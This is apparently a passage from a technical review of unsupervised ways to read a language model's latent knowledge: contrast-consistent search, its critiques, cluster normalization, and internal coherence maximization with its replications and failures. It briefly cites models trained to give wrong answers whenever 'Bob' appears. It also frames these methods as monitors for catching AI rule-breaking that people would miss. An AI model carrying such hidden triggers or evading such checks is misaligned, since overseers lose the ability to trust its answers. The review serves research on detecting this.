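|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by a mean of four points, excluding T0, whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Most of that gain came from T5, and the average gain on the other four models was just under two points. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. All six models are small and old by current standards.

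Some evidence suggested that the probes had found something general. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained separately on each one. CCS could also work when a model's outputs weren't very useful. Burns and colleagues tested a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the label in the middle of the text, so the output at the last token had no obvious connection to the answer. On Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93.7%, while answers based on the model's outputs scored 71.6%.

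Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and absurd answers, such as that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS, using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This test is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can know the right answer while giving a wrong one. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop in zero-shot accuracy may reflect an unusual prompt. The result also depended on which activations the probe used. The accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the activations of UnifiedQA's decoder, which produces the output, and this drop was similar to that of the zero-shot answers. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that deceive people. For a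 clearer test, other researchers have since trained models to make errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*.

### Any yes-no feature can satisfy the loss

The case for CCS rests on the claim that few features other than truth are consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is wrong as a claim about the loss. Their first theorem takes any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and defines a probe by

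p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The loss of this probe is

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² + min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0 + 0

The first term cancels, and the second is zero because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) must be zero. The probe's averaged answer is h(q). For example, h could be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest. The probe would then answer "Yes" to the first group and "No" to the second. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would contain no knowledge about cats or anything else.

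Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probabilities in between. Farquhar and colleagues show that one can take any probe and change its answers to match any other yes-no rule without changing its loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with the rule, they replace each probability p with 1 − p, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, which in the original looks only for probabilities near 0 and so favors low ones. The corrected term is

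min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

With this term, the total loss is 0.02 both before and after the change. With the original term, it would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe can compute the same function. When many solutions have the same loss, the one that training reaches depends on inductive bias, which comes from the model, the prompt, the form of the probe and the training algorithm. This bias may happen to favor truth, but the loss does not ensure that it will do so again with another model or dataset. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CCS finds knowledge.

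### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and two versions of T5. In the first, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and ended each prompt with a random word, "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. They trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points, and also tried PCA and another standard method that sorts the activations into two clusters.

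On Chinchilla, all three methods worked well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to chance. PCA and clustering separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still worked well, so the activations contained the sentiment of the reviews.

A probe can't get a low loss by giving 1 to every text that ends in "Banana". Both texts in a contrast pair end in the same word, so both would get 1, for a loss of 2 under the original formula. To get a low loss using the random word, the probe must combine it with the label, giving 1 to "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed", and 0 to the other two combinations. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations have a direction for that combination. Truth here is a similar combination of label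 and sentiment, since a text is true when its label matches the sentiment of the review.

Another experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the sentiment of the review itself. With a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her beliefs.

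The next experiment removed the explicit opinion. In the prompt's examples, Alice sorted texts by topic but gave wrong answers about companies because of her anti-capitalist views. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though the probes were mostly right on other topics. PCA and clustering were less affected, and so was the instruction-trained T5.

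Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. They expect later methods with stricter consistency requirements to avoid bananas and sheds but to have trouble with characters such as Alice, whose beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The same problem appears in the vault example. A human simulator that reports the diamond as safe will also deny that it is missing, so it passes a consistency check just as a direct translator would.

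Burns has suggested that a model may represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted these features, and the number may differ between models.

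### How much the consistency loss contributes

The PCA column in the table above gives another reason to doubt that CCS works because of its loss. For PCA, Burns and colleagues took the difference between the two normalized activations in each pair, found the direction in which the differences varied most, and split the questions at zero along that direction. PCA averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods gave the same answer more often than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

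PCA does not ignore consistency altogether, however. If X and Y are the values of φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻) along some direction, both with an average of zero, then

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) uses this formula to explain why CCS also favors directions with high variance. The contrast pairs and the normalization seem to account for most of the performance of both methods.

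Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B. On five datasets where CCS did well, probes trained only on the confidence loss scored between 81% and 100%, almost as well as full CCS. Probes trained only on the consistency loss scored between 60% and 70%. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. Along a direction with little variation, every probability is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in a contrast pair add up to about one, as the consistency loss requires, even if the direction is meaningless.

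They argue that consistency should be measured relative to how much the activations vary, and they built a version of the method on this principle. This version is about as accurate as CCS, and it has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. PCA also failed in some cases where CCS did not. When they read the activations at the final period of a sentence instead of at the answer, PCA's accuracy dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets, while the typical CCS probe stayed above 90%.

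In one follow-up experiment, probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of each probe's two signs explains only a little of this, since coin flips scored the same way would average about 52% on a test of 400 questions. The rest must come from the contrast pairs, which can make the difference between true and false so large that it can be detected along many directions. CCS still did better than the random probes, but its results are less impressive when compared with 75% instead of 50%. The same experiment produced 20 CCS probes for UnifiedQA, each at right angles to all the others, with only a slight loss of accuracy along the way. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the one direction a model uses for truth.

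### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They averaged the activations of the two texts in each contrast pair. Truth has opposite values in the two texts, so it should cancel out, while anything the texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains. They then clustered the pairs by these averages and normalized each cluster separately.

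A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose the direction that combines the random word and the label has these values:

| | "positive" | "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana" | +1 | −1 |
| "Shed" | −1 | +1 |

Ordinary normalization subtracts the average of all the "positive" texts, which is zero for the distraction, so the distraction stays. Within the banana cluster, that average is +1, so subtracting it removes the distraction. The truth signal remains because each cluster contains both positive and negative reviews, whose values average to about zero.

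Laurito and colleagues tested this mainly on Mistral-7B. The table shows average accuracy in percent, first with ordinary normalization and then with cluster normalization. The last two rows come from a test on true and false claims, many of them based on common misconceptions. In one version, the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith.

| Test | CCS | PCA | Supervised probe |
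|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

Cluster normalization removed much of the effect of the random words and helped CCS with Alice's opinion, but it did not reduce the effect of the professor prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect on Chinchilla, and both teams connect it with the problem of separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A simpler possibility is that the plain prompt may only have made truth less salient, and therefore harder to find without labels. The supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was still present with the plain one.

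Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. On Mistral, most of the CCS probes did poorly on the reviews, but few predicted Alice's opinion. They could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried, because CCS was accurate with either kind of normalization. The problem may therefore be less severe in some models than the results on Chinchilla suggest.

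Both kinds of normalization rely on the correct answers being balanced, which someone who doesn't know the answers can't arrange in advance. Suppose "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, and truth has a value of +1 in true texts and −1 in false ones. The average over the "Yes" texts is then 0.8, and subtracting it leaves the true ones at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. The variance along the truth direction is 36% of its value with balanced answers, so another feature can more easily dominate. Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced ones can make CCS fail.

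### Later tests of CCS

Researchers still build on CCS in work such as *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which uses it to measure how robust a model's latent knowledge is. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a further weakness of the method. In its tests, 70 of 100 CCS runs reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions asked without any earlier conversation, but after longer conversations the same probes often scored below chance on such questions. A score well below 50% means that the probe still separates true from false to some extent but labels them the wrong way round. Fixing the probe's sign once is therefore not enough, because the same direction can reverse its meaning as the context changes.

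CCS has also scored lower than a newer method that uses a model's predictions instead of its activations and looks for labels that fit together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS scored 67% on judging solutions to math problems, compared with 77% for the newer method. The scores were 63% and 91% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 53% and 68% on judging which of two chatbot replies is better. CCS scored lower even though the researchers used the golden labels to pick its best layer and the better of its two signs.

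## Training a model on labels it finds coherent

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), the newer method that outscored CCS. ICM has a base model label a set of examples, searches for the labels that fit together best, and fine-tunes the model on those labels instead of training a probe.

The method suits tasks with few possible answers. In the main experiments, each example x is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a math problem, and its label y is True or False.

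### Scoring a set of labels

The main part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

P = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, every other example with its label)

To calculate each term, the algorithm fills a prompt with the other labeled examples, adds claim xᵢ, and reads off the probability that the base model gives to yᵢ. P is high if the labels follow one rule that the model can pick up from examples, such as "correct arithmetic is True". The full score subtracts I, a count of the logical contradictions among the labels:

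U = αP − I

Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels.

Suppose the dataset contains two solutions to each of two sums: 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 3 = 6, 4 + 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 9. Two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct. The table gives the scores for five ways of labeling the four claims, in that order, using made-up probabilities and α = 50. Each contradictory pair counts twice in I, once in each direction.

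| Labels | Probability of each label, given the other three | αP | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| All True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |
| All False | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |

The correct labels in the first row score higher than the reversed ones in the second because the model was trained on a lot of text in which people call correct statements true. CCS doesn't use this association, so it can't identify which of its two groups contains the true statements. The third row labels one sum correctly and the other incorrectly, so no simple rule fits its labels.

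The last two rows score highest, although their labels contain no information about arithmetic. After three examples with the same label, a model assigns a high probability to that label for the fourth, so uniform labels are very easy to predict. Fine-tuning on them would only train the model to give the same answer to everything.

In the example, the penalty I is too small to prevent this, and Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U still left many contradictions. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly. When two labels conflict, it tries every combination the rule allows for that pair and picks the one with the highest U, so it would not leave both answers to 2 + 3 marked True.

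The rule about sums allows every claim to be labelled False, since two answers to a sum can both be wrong. When claims compare two replies, ICM can prevent this with a stricter rule that one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must be True and the other False. Without the consistency check, the search almost always gave every example the same label when comparing chatbot replies, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions.

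### Searching for the best set

A dataset of 2,560 claims has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM uses a version of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck, and does so less often as a number called the temperature falls. It starts by giving random labels to eight examples and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, which may be new or already labeled. New examples with a logical link to labeled ones get extra weight.
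2. Give it the label that the model considers most probable in light of the other labels.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Recalculate U. If U has risen, keep the change. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

The temperature T at step n is

T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 log n))

Every log-probability is below zero, so adding a label lowers U unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 90% and nothing else changes. With α = 50, U falls by 5.3, and the search accepts the label 59% of the time at the first step, 5% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000. At a probability of 60%, U falls by 25.5, and the search accepts the label 8% of the time at the first step and almost never by step 100. The search therefore tends to label easy examples first.

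Repairing contradictions before scoring helps the search correct earlier mistakes. If "2 + 3 = 6" already has the label True, a new True label for "2 + 3 = 5" creates a conflict, and the algorithm re-evaluates both labels instead of rejecting the new one.

The eight random labels show the model what the task looks like. Without them, its accuracy was close to chance. Starting with the whole dataset labeled, either randomly or with the model's own direct answers, often trapped the search in a poor solution. In a test on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, starting with eight wrong labels reduced final accuracy only moderately, because later steps can revise them.

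Once the labels are complete, the developer fine-tunes the base model on them for three passes. The fine-tuned model can judge new claims without examples in its prompt.

### Results on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models with three main tasks: judging solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and judging which of two chatbot replies to a user request was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table shows accuracy in percent after fine-tuning on labels from different sources, except for the first column, which gives approximate scores for simply asking the base model.

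| Task | No fine-tuning | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | Benchmark's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

On the first two tasks, ICM nearly matched golden labels, the benchmark's correct answers. It also beat labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training included human feedback. On Alpaca it beat human labels, but only by 2.5 points on a test of 933 comparisons. Each human training label also came from a single person, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four people.

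Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they repeated the experiments on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tested whether the models were simply tolerant of wrong labels, using control sets that were as accurate as ICM's labels but had errors in random places. Models given these examples did substantially worse than models given ICM's labels. ICM's mistakes seem to do less harm because they fit the way the model already understands the task.

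Another experiment used a task that models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. ICM reached about 80%, the same as golden labels, while five people hired to do the task averaged about 60% on a sample of 100 pairs. They were right on only 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labeled as training examples, and prompting the model with those labels did not bring out its full ability. Unsupervised elicitation is meant for this situation, but researchers could confirm the result only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

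ICM cannot find a rule that the model has no reason to consider. To show this, the team wrote a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM scored at chance, perhaps because its labels followed the model's own idea of a good poem, which has nothing to do with the sun. In a summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team says that people still have to describe the task, because the method gives them limited control over what the model learns.

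### An assistant trained without human labels

Companies often use reinforcement learning to train an assistant to write replies that a reward model scores highly. The reward model usually learns from people's judgments of how good replies are, and labels from ICM could replace those judgments.

To test this on a commercial model, Wen and colleagues had the base model of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 comparisons between replies. It judged whether one reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other, with no further guidance. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant on 250,000 episodes of math, coding and instruction-following.

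A separate reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants' replies to a standard set of prompts and gave them about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code, where the team suspects the human labels were especially good. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times as fast on chat. But the reward model also came from Anthropic, so the scores measure how well the replies met Anthropic's existing standard, not necessarily whether people would prefer them.

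Human labels have a clearer advantage in tests of the Sonnet reward models themselves. With 5,000 comparisons, the model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. It scored 66% on two difficult sets of questions, where most of the others were near chance. But the ICM model trained on 5,000 comparisons beat one trained on only 512 human labels by 6%. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than even thousands of human labels.

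This experiment used a different algorithm from the one above because long replies would not all fit in one prompt. The scalable version starts with the model's own labels and divides the data into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the rest of the data and uses the copy to relabel that part. Within each group of linked examples, it keeps the label with the highest confidence and changes the others to be consistent with it, then repeats the process. It never calculates U or uses a temperature, so the Claude result supports the general idea of training on mutually supporting labels, but not the annealing search.

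### Simpler methods that come close

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published a follow-up that asked which parts of ICM do the work. They tested simpler ways of labeling on the same datasets and measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

share recovered = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without it) / (accuracy with golden labels − accuracy without it)

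Suppose a base model scores 50% and training it on golden labels raises its score to 70%. If another method raises the score from 50% to 68%, it has recovered 90% of the gap.

The simplest method, random few-shot prompting, puts a few examples in the prompt and labels half of them True and half False at random. The random labels carry no information, but the examples still show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy to within one point of prompts with golden labels. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

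Bootstrapping uses the model's own predictions as labels. The model first answers some questions directly. Those answers then serve as labels in eight-example prompts for more questions, and the new answers are used in longer prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues combined this with a consistency rule. When several solutions to a math problem gave different answers, they labeled the solution the model was most confident in as True, along with any that gave the same answer, and labeled the rest as False.

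The table gives the share of the gap each method recovered across the three main datasets. The last column gives the results of labeling 512 examples at a time and fine-tuning the model on each batch before labeling the next.

| Labels | Used in prompts | Used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Even without bootstrapping, fine-tuning the model on its own direct answers, after making them consistent, worked almost as well as using golden labels on Alpaca and GSM8K. The updated model had to label each new batch, because labeling everything once at the start did significantly worse. Choosing only the most confident predictions helped little after the first round of bootstrapping, so it may not matter much that ICM labels easy examples first.

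Part of the gain on these benchmarks therefore comes from making the task clear to the base model. The original prompts also made the starting point look worse because they ended with a space. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so the model tended to predict a number next. Removing the space improved results slightly for direct answers and more for random few-shot prompts. ICM's published scores came from the flawed prompts, so the comparison with ICM is uneven.

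Author gender is a partial exception. With random labels, the model did much worse at this task than when asked directly, but one round of bootstrapping was enough to match golden labels. The gap between direct answers and golden labels was also small. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% and 78%, compared with about 65% and 80% in the original experiments.

Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was the main reason for ICM's success. In a comment on the forum post announcing *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a mentor of the follow-up team was more doubtful about this after seeing the team's results, and another person who had tried to replicate the work found that consistency mattered much more. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because bootstrapping chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, which tends to make the labels predictable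 from one another even though it doesn't measure P. The follow-up casts doubt on whether the explicit score and the slow search are needed, but not on the value of labels that support one another.

### Cost and failed reproductions

ICM also takes a lot of computation. Each time it recalculates P, it has to run the model once for every example labeled so far, so labeling n examples takes at least about n²/2 runs. That is 33,000 runs for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with a 70-billion-weight Llama on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. For this reason, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later used bootstrapping instead of ICM.

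The follow-up team could not reproduce ICM's labels on the two datasets they tried, even with the published code and settings that the original team had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then dropped to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell gradually to 60%. Other researchers told the follow-up team that they had had similar trouble.

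Stopping ICM when accuracy peaked would have given much better labels, but a developer without the correct answers can't tell when that happens. In these runs, ICM lacked the stability that an unsupervised method needs.

### More data helps golden labels most

The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased this to about 30,000 on GSM8K and Alpaca, training on golden labels improved results by around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data. Labeling everything once, instead of relabeling as the model changed, prevented this collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM itself at this size.

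A few thousand examples may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, while tens of thousands of correct labels also teach it something new. A model's own labels can't teach it anything new. Matching golden labels on a small dataset is therefore a weak test, and it doesn't show that training has drawn out everything that correct labels could.

### Leakage in TruthfulQA

The TruthfulQA result has a further problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes its consistency rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments grouped answers by their correct labels. Two answers to a question had to receive the same label if the benchmark marked both true or both false, and different labels otherwise. The rule therefore revealed which answers belonged together, though not which group was true.

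One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its national government. The dataset's proposed answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same correct label. The rule requires them to be all True or all False, so a model that can label Rome confidently can infer the other three labels. All True is also easy to rule out, because four cities can't all be the biggest.

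This probably accounts for only part of the result. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency check, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. But the follow-up used the same grouping to keep the comparison fair, so its consistency results on TruthfulQA have the same weakness. GSM8K and Alpaca provide cleaner evidence, since their rules depend only on the content of the solutions and claims.

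### Why coherent labels might be right

Labels that fit together need not be true, so ICM's success calls for an explanation. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of its joint probability according to the model, adding one label at a time:

χ = Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, the examples before n with their labels)

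This is close to mutual predictability, but P is calculated by predicting each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to two claims both being labeled True, but a 100% probability to either label given the other. P is then zero, the highest possible value, while χ is log 0.01, or about −4.6. P doesn't account for how improbable the whole set of labels is, which helps explain why uniform labels can score so well.

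Qiu and colleagues consider a developer who has some correct labels and uses coherence to choose among ways of labeling the rest. They prove that the accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model used to judge coherence is as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. A pretrained model is the natural candidate because it has learned from so much text. On this account, the supervision comes from pretraining, and the search for coherent labels applies what the model knows about some questions to others.

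The theorem covers a worst-case lower bound, so it doesn't show that coherence beats other approaches in ordinary cases. The argument for using no labels at all rests on a conjecture. Qiu and colleagues expect most sets of coherent but false answers to score poorly because those answers conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. They leave open whether coherence is enough to single out the truth, and a popular misconception could also be coherent.

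Their experiments show some of the same instability as the follow-up's. They had a small Llama model repeatedly rewrite its answers to 100 math problems, using its other answers as examples. In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, so the team made half of each new draw come from the original prompt. With the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but again, nobody could pick that round without knowing the answers.

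### Moral judgments and the values of groups

Correct labels are especially hard to define for moral questions, because people disagree about the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to such questions with four base models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. It measured accuracy as agreement with the people who labeled the datasets.

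On 2,024 everyday judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. They were more accurate than the chatbot versions of the same models and about as accurate as models fine-tuned on human labels.

The second dataset, ETHICS, divides its questions by moral framework. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the base model's direct answers and of ICM's labels.

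| Framework | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 → 86 | 67 → 96 | – |
| Duties and justice | about 58 → 80 | – | under 80 → 94 |
| Utilitarianism | 52 → 60 | 49 → 60 | 76 → 82 |

ICM did worst on utilitarianism, which here means judging which of two experiences is more pleasant. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason is that the two experiences can differ only slightly in pleasantness, as in one pair where a game of hide and seek either makes a little brother giggle or tires him out enough for a nap.

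A third test measured social bias. It combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, and counted how often a model failed to affirm that a group had a right. Base models failed on 11.97% of statements, chatbots on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. However, a model that answered True to every statement would make no errors on this test. Mutual predictability favors uniform labels, so some of the improvement may come from that preference instead of a better grasp of human rights.

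*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to find the values of particular groups, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a political party. ICM labeled survey questions as a member of the group might answer them, and the labeled questions were used as examples in a chatbot's prompt. With these examples, Llama 70B predicted the most common answer in each country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples had real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Results were also close on two other datasets, one about preferred styles of reply and one with open-ended political questions.

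Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test of whether coherence matters apart from accuracy. They changed ICM's labels at random until they had a less coherent set with the same accuracy, and performance fell by about eight points on both surveys. In the survey of countries, the model did no better with the altered examples than with no examples. This agrees with the original control, but neither experiment compared ICM with bootstrapping, which might produce equally coherent labels with less compute.

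The method did not help with every group. Examples from ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and worsened them for Brazil. On the smallest OLMo model, the examples lowered performance on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little text from some populations to represent their values clearly. For such groups, they found that human answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped substantially more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

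## How unsupervised elicitation fails on harder data

ICM and bootstrapping came close to golden labels on standard benchmarks, but Canavan and colleagues argue that those benchmarks are unusually favorable. Most of them meet three conditions: no feature is more salient to the model than truth, about half of the training examples are true, and every question has an answer the model can give. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues acknowledge in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that their own good results came under all three conditions.

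A developer who wants to catch AI systems breaking rules in ways that people would miss can't rely on any of these conditions. A common human misconception may be more salient than the truth, nearly all the examples will show no rule-breaking, and some will be too unclear to judge. Canavan and colleagues therefore built datasets that each break one condition, and tested existing methods on them with two Llama 3.1 base models.

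| Condition | Data that break it | Model size |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is the most salient feature | Math with added distractions, political statements, comments on news sites | 8 billion weights |
| True and false examples are balanced | Math solutions | 8 billion |
| | Computer commands | 8 and 70 billion |
| The model can answer every question | Math mixed with political opinions | 70 billion |

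Canavan and colleagues tested methods that give each claim a truth score. The prompting methods were direct questions, prompts with randomly labeled examples, and bootstrapping. Their score is the log-probability of a positive answer minus that of a negative one. The probes, which included CCS, PCA and random directions, score a claim by how far apart its two contrast texts lie along the probe's direction. A supervised probe and prompts with golden labels served as upper limits.

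They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy questions that people can label and hoping the result carries over to hard ones. For this, they trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to set each unsupervised probe's sign, as in earlier tests of CCS. They also read activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary math problems.

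### When another feature is more salient than truth

In the first test, Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and the task was to judge whether the first solution was better. They picked one of the two at random and made it stand out. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer. In others, the solution they picked had extra exclamation points and question marks, or its verbs were in the past or future tense.

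The professor's opinion cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their usual accuracy with odd punctuation, and within 2 points with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that agreement with a person is much more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Farquhar and colleagues had already used Alice's opinions to show that CCS can follow a character instead of the truth, and these results show the same problem in prompting and easy-to-hard methods.

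A professor is usually right about school math, so part of the drop may come from the model treating the professor's opinion as evidence. Cluster normalization, which had removed much of the effect of "Banana" and "Shed", made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA here, possibly because it needs prompts that fall into a few clear groups and the professor gives a different number for each problem.

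LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, makes a cleaner test because its labels for political leaning and factual accuracy are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the answers still matched the political labels better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many probes into one score. A small model may not know whether many of these statements are true, but ignorance alone would produce answers unrelated to either set of labels.

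The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains comments from news sites labeled for qualities such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. Bootstrapping had failed on LIAR, and the PCA ensembles that did well on LIAR failed here, so no method worked on both datasets.

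ICM had failed the poem test because nothing in the prompt indicated that the sun was the relevant feature. Here the prompt specified the right feature, but most methods still found the more salient one.

### When nearly all the examples are alike

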